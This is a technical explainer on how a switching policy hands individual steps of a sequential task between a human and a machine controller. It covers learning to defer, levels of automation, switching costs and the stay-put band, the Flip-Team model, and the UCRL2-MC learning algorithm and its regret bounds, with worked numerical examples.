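# Switching control between humans and machines step by step in sequential decisions

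## Handing over single steps: the setting and its basic terms

Steering a car, treating a chronic illness and flying a landing approach all require a series of decisions, each made in a situation shaped by the earlier ones. When a person and a machine can share these decisions, each step must be assigned to one of them. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as learning to defer or switching control, and human-factors engineers study it as traded control or adaptive automation. Under all these names, the problem has much the same parts: a task that unfolds over time, two or more possible controllers, and a switching policy. A controller is the person or machine that chooses the action at a step, and the switching policy is the rule that picks the controller.

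### A ten-step drive

In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) built a small driving simulator that contains all of these parts. A car moves forward one row at a time on a road three lanes wide. Each cell holds clear road, grass, a stone or another car, and entering it incurs a penalty of 0, 2, 4 or 10 respectively. Whoever is driving can steer left, go straight or steer right. Other cars fill none, 10% or 20% of the cells, depending on whether traffic is absent, light or heavy.

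Suppose a drive starts on an empty road with the machine in control. At step 4 the first cars appear and the human takes over. By step 5 traffic is heavy, and the car, in the middle lane, has a stone ahead to the left, another car straight ahead and grass to the right. The human steers onto the grass, which costs 2. Traffic then thins, the road is empty again at step 9, and the machine resumes. (This run is an illustration. In the simulator each row keeps the traffic level of the row before with probability 0.98 or 0.99, so most ten-step drives end in the traffic they began in.)

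Each transfer of control is a *handoff*, and a handoff to the human is a *takeover*. The other basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequential decisions. The *state* is the description of the situation that a controller acts on. Here it has five entries: the traffic level, the type of cell under the car, and the types of the three cells the car could enter next. At step 5 the state is (heavy, road, stone, car, grass). An *action* is one of the three steering moves. Each controller has its own *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The *trajectory* records the whole run, here as ten triples of state, controller and action. The *horizon* is the number of steps, here ten.

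A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, costs and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Its defining assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the car is in the middle lane now, how it got there doesn't affect what happens next.

The *value* of a state is the total cost to expect from that point to the horizon. If $c(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, $L$ the horizon and $\pi$ the policy that the driver follows, then

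$$V_t^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{L} c(s_j,a_j) \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right] = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

The right-hand side splits the value into the cost of the current step and the value of the next state. Lower values are better here. Papers that use rewards instead of costs define value the same way, but treat higher values as better.

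Switching between two drivers can help because the human does better among cars and the machine does better on an empty road. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues trained the machine only on drives that start without traffic, and its policy is close to optimal on those. The human in their experiments is also a program. It estimates the cost of each of the three cells ahead with a random error, which has a standard deviation of 2 in the main experiment, and steers for the cell with the lowest estimate. It almost never mistakes a car for clear road, because their costs differ by 10, but when the choice is between road and grass it picks the grass about one time in four. The size of the human's advantage therefore depends on the error the researchers chose.

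### Deferring a single prediction

With a horizon of one step the problem becomes much simpler. A model receives an input, such as a photograph of a mole, and either answers or leaves the answer to an expert, who may be a person or another model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, gave this problem the name *learning to defer*. Later versions add a fee for consulting the expert, as Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, do. Write $h(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$, $M$ for the expert's answer, $Y$ for the truth, $\ell$ for the loss from a wrong answer and $\beta(x)$ for the fee. The best policy defers when

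$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(M,Y)\mid x] + \beta(x) \;<\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),Y)\mid x].$$

For one input the comparison might look like this:

- Model answers: expected loss 0.30, no fee, total 0.30.
- Expert answers: expected loss 0.10, fee 0.15, total 0.25.

The expert is worth asking here, but at any fee above 0.20, the expected reduction in loss, the model should answer itself. Both expected losses depend only on the input, because the decision to pay comes before the expert's answer.

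This rule differs from the older practice of rejection learning, in which a model abstains whenever it is unsure and every abstention carries the same fixed penalty, no matter who takes over the case. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's loss is the same on every input. Real experts do better on some inputs than on others. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is bad at recognising melanoma without pigment, working alongside a doctor who is worse at it. If the model errs on 40% of such cases and the doctor on 45%, deferring would increase errors even if it carried no penalty, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor is very good, deferring can reduce errors even when the model is fairly confident.

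### What changes over many steps

The cost rule for one prediction assumes, as Montreuil and colleagues state explicitly, that obtaining an answer does not change what the answer is about. A weather forecast, for example, does not affect the weather. The assumption fails for steering a car, because steering affects where the car will be.

Suppose a driver in heavy traffic is in the middle lane, with clear road both straight ahead and to the right. Both moves have a cost of 0, so a rule that compares only their immediate costs ranks them equally. But at the following step the car can enter any of three cells from the middle lane, and only two from an outer lane. In the simulator's heavy traffic, half of all cells are road, 20% are grass, 10% are stone and 20% are cars. Even if the driver always chooses the reachable cell with the lowest cost, the average cost of that step is 0.35 from the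 middle lane and 0.92 from the outer one. Switching control from a driver who would move right to one who would stay in the middle can therefore reduce the average cost of the following step by 0.57, although the cost of the current step is the same.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, make the same criticism of earlier deferral methods, which they call myopic. In their example, a treatment policy recommends keeping a patient on pills when a clinician would switch to injections. The harm may appear only later, when it can't be undone. Deferring early at every visit isn't a good solution either, because it uses up the clinician's time.

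A second difference is that the expert may have to start from a bad position the machine created. With a single prediction, the expert gets the case as it came in, but a driver who takes over at step 5 starts wherever the machine's first four moves left the car. The driver may be unable to recover easily, even from a position they would never have got into themselves. An expert's error rate on tasks handled from the beginning is therefore an unreliable guide to their performance after a late takeover.

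Each switch of control also puts an extra mental load on the person. For this reason, when two patterns of control have equal performance and an equal amount of human driving, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prefer the one with fewer switches. Their formal model assumes that drivers drive the same way however often control changes, though they concede that people often don't.

### Switching, blending and advice

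Handing over a step is one way to combine two controllers. In *switching*, exactly one controller chooses the action at each step. In *blending*, the system merges commands from both into one action, for instance by a weighted average. In *advice*, one controller suggests an action and the other decides. At step 5 of the drive, switching lets the human alone steer right. With advice, the machine would light up an arrow on the dashboard, which the human could ignore. Blending would work badly there, because if the machine steers left around the obstacle and the human steers right, the average of the two commands would send the car straight into it.

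Buying advice involves much the same calculation. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses an expert and what extra information, if any, to buy for that expert. A source is worth buying when it lowers that expert's expected loss by more than it costs. The same source may correct one expert's mistakes but add little for another. The chosen expert makes the decision with or without extra information.

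The engineering vocabulary goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how an operator and a computer could jointly run remote-controlled submersibles and their mechanical arms. Two of its terms are still in use. Human and computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when they work on it at different times. The report also introduced the scale of levels of automation. In Sheridan's simplified 1992 version, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves at level 5, and unless the human vetoes it in time at level 6. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the human afterwards, always at level 7, on request at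 level 8 and at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

Switching, as used here, is traded control, while blending is one kind of shared control. Another kind is haptic shared control, in which driver and machine both apply force to the same steering wheel. de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, exclude warnings and decision aids from shared control because the human still makes the decision and carries it out alone. Usage is not settled, though. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, counts it as sharing when a driver steers and a computer holds the speed. De Winter and colleagues look at each control input separately and would call the speed traded and the steering manual. Their approach is more useful for a step-by-step analysis because it specifies who performs each action.

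The levels describe how authority is divided at a given moment. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system that tells the pilots to climb but leaves the climbing to them is at level 4. The scale does not specify when to move between levels, and the ten-step drive jumps from near the top of the scale to the bottom and back. No single level is always best. Inagaki describes simulating an emergency procedure in a nuclear power plant with Furukawa and Niwa. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 gave the lowest mental workload. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a similar conflict in an experiment with thirty people on a simulated control task. Automating the execution of decisions helped operators most while everything worked, but taking them out of execution made recovery worse when the automation failed.

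### How long a handoff lasts and who starts it

A handoff can cover one step, a segment (a run of consecutive steps under one controller) or the rest of the task. Joshi and colleagues define deferral for one step at a time. The expert acts once, and the decision whether to defer comes up again at the next step. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues also choose at every step, but their switching policy takes into account who acted at the previous step, so it can favour keeping the same controller. Segments then form without a preset length. Inagaki gives an example of handing over the rest of a task. Pilots have programmed an automatic landing, but a strong south wind leads the air traffic controller to send them to the opposite runway, which lacks the equipment for automatic landing. They disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand.

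These options differ greatly in how many ways they allow control to be assigned. With two controllers and ten steps, there are 1,024 ways to assign the steps. If the human may take over for at most one unbroken segment, 56 remain. If the machine starts and a takeover is final, there are 11, because the takeover can happen at any of the ten steps or never. A final handoff is easy for the people involved to follow and easy to plan for, but it rules out the drive described above, in which the machine resumes once the road is clear.

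In the runway example, a third party triggers the handoff. More often the human triggers it by pressing a button, or the machine does, as in emergency braking. De Winter and colleagues list other triggers, including the car's location and signs that the driver is distracted. In some combat aircraft, the computer warns the pilot of a collision with the ground and takes control only if the pilot fails to respond.

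People have long disagreed about whether a machine should be able to take control on its own initiative. One school, human-centred automation, reserves the final say for the human, which rules out levels 6 and above. Inagaki cites a counterargument by the engineer William Rouse that people need help most when they are overloaded, and that someone with enough attention to spare for summoning and supervising an aid could probably have managed without it. The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed. Hancock, Arthur and Caird had people do several tasks at once and found that they managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to automate one of the other tasks. Harris and colleagues found that leaving the choice to people could be less beneficial when the workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. They also found that tired participants were less likely to turn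 the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it.

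## What a switching policy minimises, and what a switching cost does

Whether the human or the machine starts the handoffs, a designer needs a way to tell a good pattern of control from a bad one. Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, the later, published version of the driving study, do this by adding up three costs at each step of a run:

$$c(\tau \mid s_1,d_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big[\,c_e(s_t,a_t)+c_c(d_t)+c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})\,\big].$$

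Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $d_t$ is the controller at step $t$, and $d_0$ is the controller before the run begins. The environment cost $c_e$ covers what happens in the world, such as driving over grass. The control cost $c_c$ is the cost of having a given controller act for one step. The switching cost $c_x$ is zero if the controller stays the same and positive if it changes. The best switching policy has the lowest expected total cost.

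In one set of simulations, Balazadeh and colleagues set a cost of 0.2 for each step of human driving, 0.1 for each switch and zero for each of the machine's steps. In another, they set all three costs to zero, and the learned policy gave the human control more often in heavy traffic.

### Why the previous controller is part of the state

Suppose the car is on an empty road at step 9. Giving the machine control adds a switching cost of 0.1 if the human drove at step 8, and nothing if the machine did. The five entries of the simulator's state don't record who drove at step 8, so the cost of this decision would depend on something outside the state, and the task would no longer be a Markov decision process. Balazadeh and colleagues therefore add the previous controller to the state. With two possible drivers, this only doubles the simulator's roughly 1,900 states.

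The extra entry can also represent a driver who performs differently just after a handoff, such as a human who steers badly on the first step after taking over. Balazadeh and colleagues point out that the theory still holds if a controller's policy depends on who acted at the previous step. If the bad steering lasted several steps, the state would also need to include the time since the handoff.

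When all the controllers' policies and the transition probabilities are known, backward induction gives the best switching policy, as Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues showed in the first version of the study. The calculation starts at the last step and works towards the first. Let $q_t(s,d)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ to the end if $d$ acts now and all later choices of controller are optimal, leaving out any charge for switching at step $t$ itself. Then

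$$q_t(s,d)=c_c(d)+\sum_a p_d(a\mid s)\Big[c_e(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s',d)\Big],$$

$$V_t(s,d_{t-1})=\min_{d}\big\{q_t(s,d)+c_x(d,d_{t-1})\big\},\qquad V_{L+1}=0,$$

where $p_d(a\mid s)$ is the probability that controller $d$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The controller that achieves the minimum should act. Each extra step adds one more round of the same calculation, whereas it doubles the number of ways to assign the steps to two controllers.

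### The stay-put band

Now suppose there are two controllers, a machine $M$ and a human $H$, and every switch costs $x$ in either direction. If the machine has control, the choice is between $q_t(s,M)$ and $q_t(s,H)+x$, so the human should take over only if

$$q_t(s,M)-q_t(s,H)>x.$$

If the human has control, the machine should take over only if $q_t(s,H)-q_t(s,M)>x$. Whenever the two expected costs differ by $x$ or less, whoever has control should keep it. Within this range, the stay-put band, the best choice in a given state depends on who acted last.

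A thermostat works in a similar way. If it turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, at 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which it was before. *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) studies a related problem in continuous time, in which a randomly fluctuating quantity runs in one of two modes and each change of mode has a fixed cost. It considers policies with two thresholds and policies that never switch after the start.

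The band also limits how much harm a bad starting controller can do. For any state, $V_t(s,M)$ and $V_t(s,H)$ differ by at most $x$, because the team can always switch at once at a cost of $x$. If the switching cost depends on direction, the two edges of the band move separately. A high cost for switching to the human and a low cost for switching back would make the machine keep control longer than the human does.

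### A five-step example

Take a task whose five steps run easy, hard, easy, hard, easy. The machine costs 0 on an easy step and 4 on a hard one. The human costs 1 on every step, with environment and control costs combined. The machine has control at the start, and nobody's actions affect how hard the later steps are. Four plans are worth considering:

| Human acts on | Switches | Total cost | Cheapest when |
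|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 2 and 4 | 4 | 2 + 4x | x is below 0.5 |
| Steps 2 to 4 | 2 | 3 + 2x | x is between 0.5 and 1 |
| Steps 2 to 5 | 1 | 4 + x | x is between 1 and 4 |
| No step | 0 | 8 | x is above 4 |

Giving step 3 back to the machine saves 1 but adds two switches, so it is worthwhile only if $2x<1$. Giving step 5 back also saves 1 but adds only one switch, so it is worthwhile if $x<1$. Bringing in the human for steps 2 to 5 reduces the cost of those steps from 8 to 4, which justifies a single switch if $x<4$. More generally, giving $n$ easy steps back to the machine is worthwhile if $n>2x$ when they fall between two hard steps, and if $n>x$ when they come at the end.

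As the switching cost $x$ rises, the human works for two steps, then three, then four, and then none. A designer who raises the switching cost to spare the human can thus make the human work longer. Raising the control cost is a better way to reduce human work. With $x$ at 0.75, for example, raising the human's control cost per step from 1 to 1.6 means the lowest-cost policy again uses the human only on steps 2 and 4.

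The backward recursion shows the band at work. With $x=0.75$ it gives these expected costs to the end:

| Step | If the machine acts | If the human acts | Best choice if the machine acted last | Best choice if the human acted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 4.50 | 4.75 | machine | human |
| 2 (hard) | 6.50 | 3.75 | human | human |
| 3 (easy) | 2.50 | 2.75 | machine | human |
| 4 (hard) | 4.00 | 1.75 | human | human |
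| 5 (easy) | 0.00 | 1.00 | machine | machine |

The human's 1.75 at step 4, for instance, is 1 for the step plus 0.75 for handing control back to the machine at step 5. Steps 1 and 3 fall inside the band. Since the machine starts, it acts on step 1, the human acts on steps 2 to 4, and the machine acts from step 5 on, for a total of 4.50.

A rule that considered only the current step would do worse. At step 3, the machine's cost is 0 and the human's is 1, so the rule would switch back to the machine because the saving of 1 exceeds 0.75. It would then have to switch to the human again one step later, bringing its total cost to 5.00.

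### A different quantity with the same name

In reinforcement learning theory, "switching cost" usually means something else: how often a learner changes the policy it uses, from one episode (a complete run of the task) to the next. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process*, give medicine as a motivation, because experts must approve each new treatment policy. If $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, the global switching cost over $K$ episodes is

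$$N=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mathbb{1}\{\pi_k\neq\pi_{k+1}\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the policy changes and 0 if it doesn't. The local switching cost, which Bai and colleagues studied in 2019, counts every combination of state and step at which the chosen action changes. If an update alters the action in 300 such combinations, it adds 1 to the global count and 300 to the local one.

Gao and colleagues' algorithm keeps its policy until the data contain roughly twice as much information in some direction as they did at the last update. The number of policy changes grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes, so going from a thousand episodes to a million doubles the bound on policy changes. An earlier algorithm with the same bound on total lost reward could change its policy after every episode.

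One of these costs can be high while the other is zero. If a car follows one fixed switching policy for 1,000 drives, with four handoffs per drive, there are 4,000 handoffs and no policy changes. If the machine always drives and the manufacturer updates its driving policy between consecutive drives, there are 999 policy changes and no handoffs. UCRL2-MC, the learning algorithm of Balazadeh and colleagues, recalculates its switching policy before every episode. Their objective penalises handoffs within an episode but not these recalculations.

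Ma, Yang and Szabó (2024), in *To Switch or Not to Switch?*, criticise both the global and the local count for ignoring how much the old and new policies differ. Their learner has one chance to replace an old policy $\pi_o$ with a new one $\pi_n$, and subtracts a cost $C(\pi_o,\pi_n)$ from the new policy's expected reward. Replacement is worthwhile only if the improvement exceeds the cost, the same kind of comparison as in the stay-put band. The cost can include a learning cost for unfamiliar work and a transaction cost for adjusting familiar work. For example, an employee usually finds it harder to learn a new skill than to join another team that does similar tasks.

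### What x stands for, and how to set it

Handoffs have a similar mixture of costs. A person taking over must shift attention, and there may be a delay before they are fully in control. A driver who has been watching the road needs to adjust very little, while one who has been reading has to work out the whole situation. A language model taking over from another model may have to reread the record of the earlier steps, which takes time and computation. A single number $x$ has to cover all of this in the same units as the environment cost.

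This last requirement is hard to meet. In the driving simulation, a switch costs 0.1 and a cell of grass costs 2, so twenty switches are as bad as driving over one cell of grass. Balazadeh and colleagues don't derive this ratio from measurements of drivers. They say only that the choice of costs depends on the application.

A constant $x$ is also a poor model of delay. Two seconds without a competent driver may do no harm on an empty road but cause a crash in heavy traffic. A more accurate model would let the old controller keep acting for those two seconds and count the resulting environment costs. A designer who does this should leave the delay out of $x$ to avoid counting it twice.

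Underestimating the switching cost $x$ can do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the designer of the five-step task sets $x$ at 0.4 when the true cost is 3. The chosen plan, with four switches, then costs 14, while the best plan costs 7 and the machine alone would cost 8. If instead the designer sets $x$ at 3 when it is really 0.4, the chosen plan costs 4.4 and the best one 3.6. Overestimating $x$ can never add more than 6 to the total cost in this task, because at worst it leaves the machine in control throughout. Underestimating has no such limit, because each unnecessary switch adds the true switching cost, however high that is.

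If nobody can say what the switching cost $x$ should be, it may be easier to decide how many switches a person can tolerate and then find an $x$ that produces that number. In the five-step task, any $x$ between 0.5 and 1 gives at most two switches. An exact match isn't always possible. For example, no value of $x$ makes a plan with three switches the best.

### When both sides can start a switch

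So far a single switching policy has decided who acts. Balazadeh and colleagues leave out switches that a human operator starts. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models these as a game in which the human and the machine each choose, at every step, whether to stay idle or make a move to change control. While the human has control, it passes to the machine only if both make a move. While the machine has control, it always passes to the human if both make a move, and passes with probability $p$ if only the human does. Control never changes if only the machine makes a move.

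A move costs $h$ for the human and $a$ for the machine, whether or not control passes. Both sides minimise the same total cost, so the game is equivalent to a multi-agent MDP, as Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge. The model also assumes that the team knows $p$ and how each controller acts, and that no cost is negative.

The best pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can lower the cost by changing only its own move, but there may be other equilibria. While the human has control, both sides staying idle is always an equilibrium, however much better the machine would do, because a move by one side alone adds to the cost without switching control. The two sides therefore need a way to coordinate, which the model assumes they have.

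Write $v_A$ and $v_H$ for the expected future cost with the machine or the human in control from the next step on, and let $\Delta=v_A-v_H$. A positive $\Delta$ means that the human would do better. If the human has control, both should agree to hand over to the machine when $-\Delta\geq h+a$. If the machine has control, there are three options to compare:

- Both stay idle: $v_A$.
- The human tries to override: $v_A-p\Delta+h$.
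- Both agree to hand over: $v_A-\Delta+h+a$.

An override attempt is at least as good as staying idle if $\Delta\geq h/p$, and at least as good as an agreed handoff if $\Delta\leq a/(1-p)$, so it is the best choice between these two values. Above $a/(1-p)$, the human's advantage is large enough to justify the extra $a$ for a guaranteed transfer. The range exists only if $p\geq h/(h+a)$, so when overrides are less reliable than this, the human should never attempt one alone.

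Below that value of $p$, the remaining choice is between staying idle and an agreed handoff, and the handoff is better when $\Delta>h+a$. The theorem in *Flip-Team* omits this comparison. In the paper's first example, $h$ is 0.35 and $a$ is 0.2, so the correct threshold at $p=0.4$ is 0.55. The theorem's thresholds are 0.33 and 0.875, and neither gives the right choice for every value of $\Delta$.

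That example has 40 steps, and its state is one number, the deviation from a target. The human reduces the deviation by 9% per step and the machine by 6%, but the human costs more per step. The minimum $p$ for overriding is $0.35/0.55$, or about 0.64. In the calculations, overriding first became the best choice at $p$ of about 0.68, and at $p=0.9$ it was best on 32 of the 40 steps.

The second example is a car keeping to the centre of its lane at 15 metres per second for 30 steps of a tenth of a second. Banik and Hovakimyan compare the highest possible cost over all starting deviations of a given size:

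| Policy | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Machine only | 270.19 |
| Switch at fixed intervals | 230.20 |
| Human only | 222.54 |
| Flip-Team, machine starts | 219.79 |
| Flip-Team, human starts | 219.54 |

The paper emphasises the 18.65% reduction compared with the machine alone, but the reduction compared with the human alone is only about 1%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from having the human drive. The "human" is also a formula that steers more sharply than the machine's. The example doesn't test overrides, because $p$ is 0.6 and overriding with these costs requires at least 0.67.

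In both examples, the cost of a move is proportional to the square of the deviation, or to a weighted sum of squares when the state has two parts. This simplifies the mathematics, but it makes taking over a perfectly centred car free, even though driving it still takes attention. When the state is a single deviation, its square appears on both sides of every comparison and cancels out. The best choice then depends on the step number and on who has control, but not on how far the system is from its target, so a rule like this could not bring in the human in response to heavy traffic.

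The meaning of $p$ is also unsettled. In *Flip-Team* it is the probability that an override attempt succeeds, which might depend on delays in the interface. A companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), uses the same equations but describes $p$ as the human's propensity to intervene, which is high for an alert operator and low for a tired or trusting one. The equations fit the first meaning better, because they apply the full $h$ whatever $p$ is. A failed attempt still takes attention, but an operator who never tries uses none. The companion paper outlines how to estimate $p$ from people's interventions, and leaves checking it against real operators to future work.

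## Learning when to switch from experience

Backward induction finds the best switching policy only if the designer already knows how each controller acts and how the environment responds. A manufacturer knows neither when a new customer first drives a partly automated car. It has to learn both while the customer and the machine are driving, and drives made with a poor switching policy incur higher costs than necessary. Balazadeh and colleagues designed the algorithm UCRL2-MC for this situation. The designer still has to supply the three costs, but the algorithm learns the rest from the team's runs.

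### Two layers in every step

UCRL2-MC uses a *two-layer Markov decision process*, which treats separately the two uncertain events at each step of a shared task, the controller's choice of action and the environment's move to a new state. Suppose the state is $s$ and the switching policy picks controller $d$. In the first layer, $d$ takes action $a$ with probability $p_d(a\mid s)$, and the team incurs the control cost and any switching cost. In the second layer, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, and the team incurs the environment cost.

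A general-purpose learning algorithm would treat the choice of controller as the action and estimate a single merged probability:

$$p(s'\mid s,d)=\sum_a p_d(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

Merging the layers wastes data. Suppose that in one state the machine has steered to the right 30 times and the human 70 times. What happens to a car after it steers to the right doesn't depend on who turned the wheel, so all 100 observations help to estimate the second layer. In the merged version, the machine's moves can't be used to estimate what would happen under the human, or vice versa.

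The separation helps even more when a new driver arrives. The second layer describes the road, which is the same for every driver, so the algorithm only has to learn the new driver's habits. The merged probabilities mix the previous driver's habits with the behaviour of the road, so they are of little use for anyone else.

### UCRL2-MC step by step

The algorithm works in episodes, here drives of ten steps, and goes through the same five stages for each one.

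The algorithm counts how often each controller has acted in each state and which actions it took. It also counts how often each action has been taken in each state, by any controller, and which state came next. From these counts, it estimates how likely each controller is to take each action and how likely each next state is. If a combination has never come up, the algorithm treats all outcomes as equally likely.

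**Confidence sets.** Around each estimate, the algorithm draws a set of probabilities that the data do not rule out. For a controller's habits before episode $k$, the set contains every distribution $p_d$ for which

$$\sum_a\big|p_d(a\mid s)-\hat p_d(a\mid s)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\log\!\big((k-1)^7L^7\,|S||D|\,2^{|A|+1}/\delta\big)}{\max\{1,N_k(s,d)\}}}.$$

Here $\hat p_d$ is the estimate, $N_k(s,d)$ is the number of times $d$ has acted in $s$, and $|S|$, $|D|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states, controllers and actions. The designer chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. Quadrupling the number of observations halves the width of the set. The sets for the environment have the same form, with $|A|$ and $|S|$ in place of $|D|$ and $|A|$, respectively.

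**Optimistic planning.** The algorithm then runs the backward recursion, but at each point it uses the most favourable probabilities in the confidence sets:

$$v_t(s,d_{t-1})=\min_{d}\Big\{c_c(d)+c_x(d,d_{t-1})+\min_{p_d}\sum_a p_d(a\mid s)\Big[c_e(s,a)+\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The two inner minimisations are easy to solve. Suppose a driver's estimated probabilities of going left, straight and right are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the expected costs after these moves are 1, 3 and 6. The estimated cost is then 3.5. If the set has a width of 0.4, the algorithm may move half that width, 0.2, in probability from the highest-cost action to the lowest-cost one. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the optimistic cost is 2.5.

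**Deployment.** The resulting switching policy runs for one whole episode, with the real controllers acting in the real environment.

**Update.** Every step of the episode adds to the counts, and the cycle starts again.

Optimism makes the algorithm explore. A driver with few observations in some state has a wide confidence set and so a low optimistic cost, which makes the algorithm more likely to give that driver control. If the driver does badly, the new observations narrow the set, the optimistic cost rises and the algorithm gives control to another driver. If the driver does well, the algorithm has found a good driver for that state.

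### Regret, for one team and for many

*Regret* measures how much the learning costs. It is the extra expected cost, summed over all $K$ episodes, of using the learned policies $\pi_k$ instead of the best switching policy $\pi^*$:

$$R(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[c(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[c(\tau)]\Big),\qquad T=KL.$$

If regret grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, the team is still losing as much per drive at the end as at the start. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per drive shrinks towards zero. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

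$$R(T)\le 13L\sqrt{|A||S||D|\,T\log\tfrac{|S||D|T}{\delta}}+12L|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log\tfrac{|S||A|T}{\delta}}.$$

The first term comes from learning the controllers' habits and the second from learning the environment. Ignoring logarithms, both grow with the square root of $T$, so quadrupling the number of drives roughly halves the bound on the average loss per drive.

The bound shows how fast regret can grow, but it is too loose to predict actual regret. The proof assumes that each step has a cost of at most 1, so no policy's regret over 20,000 ten-step drives can exceed 200,000. For the same number of drives in the driving simulator, with 1,875 states, three actions, two drivers and $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives about 870 million. The bound would fall below the limit that holds for any policy only after more than 600 billion drives.

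The natural comparison is with UCRL2, a general-purpose algorithm published by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer in 2010. Balazadeh and colleagues adapted it to runs of fixed length. It uses the merged probabilities. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its bound for one team is $L|S|\sqrt{|D|T}$, while the larger term in the bound for UCRL2-MC is $L|S|\sqrt{|A|T}$. Separating the layers therefore gives a worse bound for a single team whenever there are more actions than controllers, because UCRL2-MC has to learn what follows each of three actions, while UCRL2 has to learn only what follows each of two choices of driver.

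With $N$ teams on similar roads, UCRL2-MC can pool everyone's observations of the environment. Its bound becomes $L|S|\sqrt{|A|NT}+NL\sqrt{|A||S||D|T}$, where $T$ now counts the steps of each team. UCRL2 has to start from nothing for every team, so its bound is $N$ times as large as for one. In the driving simulator the two compare as follows, again without constants and logarithms:

| Teams | UCRL2-MC bound divided by UCRL2 bound |
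|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.16 |

A carmaker with many customers is thus the case that suits the method best.

### What the simulations found

Balazadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on the ten-step, three-lane drive described earlier. They ran 20,000 episodes with a single team of one machine and one simulated human. Each episode started with no, light or heavy traffic, chosen at random. In example drives from around episode 3,000, the algorithm left the machine in control in low traffic and switched to the human when traffic increased.

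UCRL2-MC and UCRL2 had similar regret, which grew more slowly than the number of steps. So the worse bound for one team made little difference in practice. When the machine or the human drove alone, regret grew linearly, as it must for any suboptimal fixed policy.

A second experiment ran ten teams for 5,000 episodes each. All ten used the same machine, but the simulated humans differed in how accurately they judged the cells ahead, with the standard deviation of their errors drawn at random between 0 and 4. UCRL2-MC, which pooled data about the road, had much lower regret than UCRL2.

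The researchers varied the number of controllers and actions in RiverSwim, a standard test problem with six states in a row. With two controllers, UCRL2-MC did worse relative to UCRL2 as the number of actions rose from 2 to 16. With two actions and more controllers, it did better than UCRL2, and both results match the theory.

All the experiments used a simulated human driver that followed the same rule in every drive, and the other cars on the road never moved. The results show that the algorithm can learn the fixed behavior of two programs, which is what the theorem guarantees. Balazadeh and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

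### Learning what to do as well as when

UCRL2-MC keeps the controllers fixed, but Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, train one of them while learning when to switch. They start with a default policy that can act at every step, such as a hand-written program or a person. Besides its usual actions, the learner has a lazy action, which leaves the step to the default policy. Every other action carries a penalty $\eta$, so the learner has a reason to act only where it matters.

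The best rule compares the penalty with a quantity that Jacq and colleagues call the *lazy-gap*:

$$G(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after action $a$, minus later penalties, and $\bar\pi$ is the default policy. The learner should take control if the gap $G(s)$ exceeds the penalty $\eta$. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 4 and 1, and the default policy picks among them uniformly at random. Its average value is 5, which is 5 less than the best action's value, so taking control is worthwhile for any penalty below 5.

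$\eta$ is a control cost, and the model has no switching cost, so a hundred one-step takeovers have the same total control cost as one takeover of a hundred steps. The rule therefore has no stay-put band, and the state need not include the previous controller. This simplifies learning, but the rule could switch far too often when each handoff is a burden, as it is for people.

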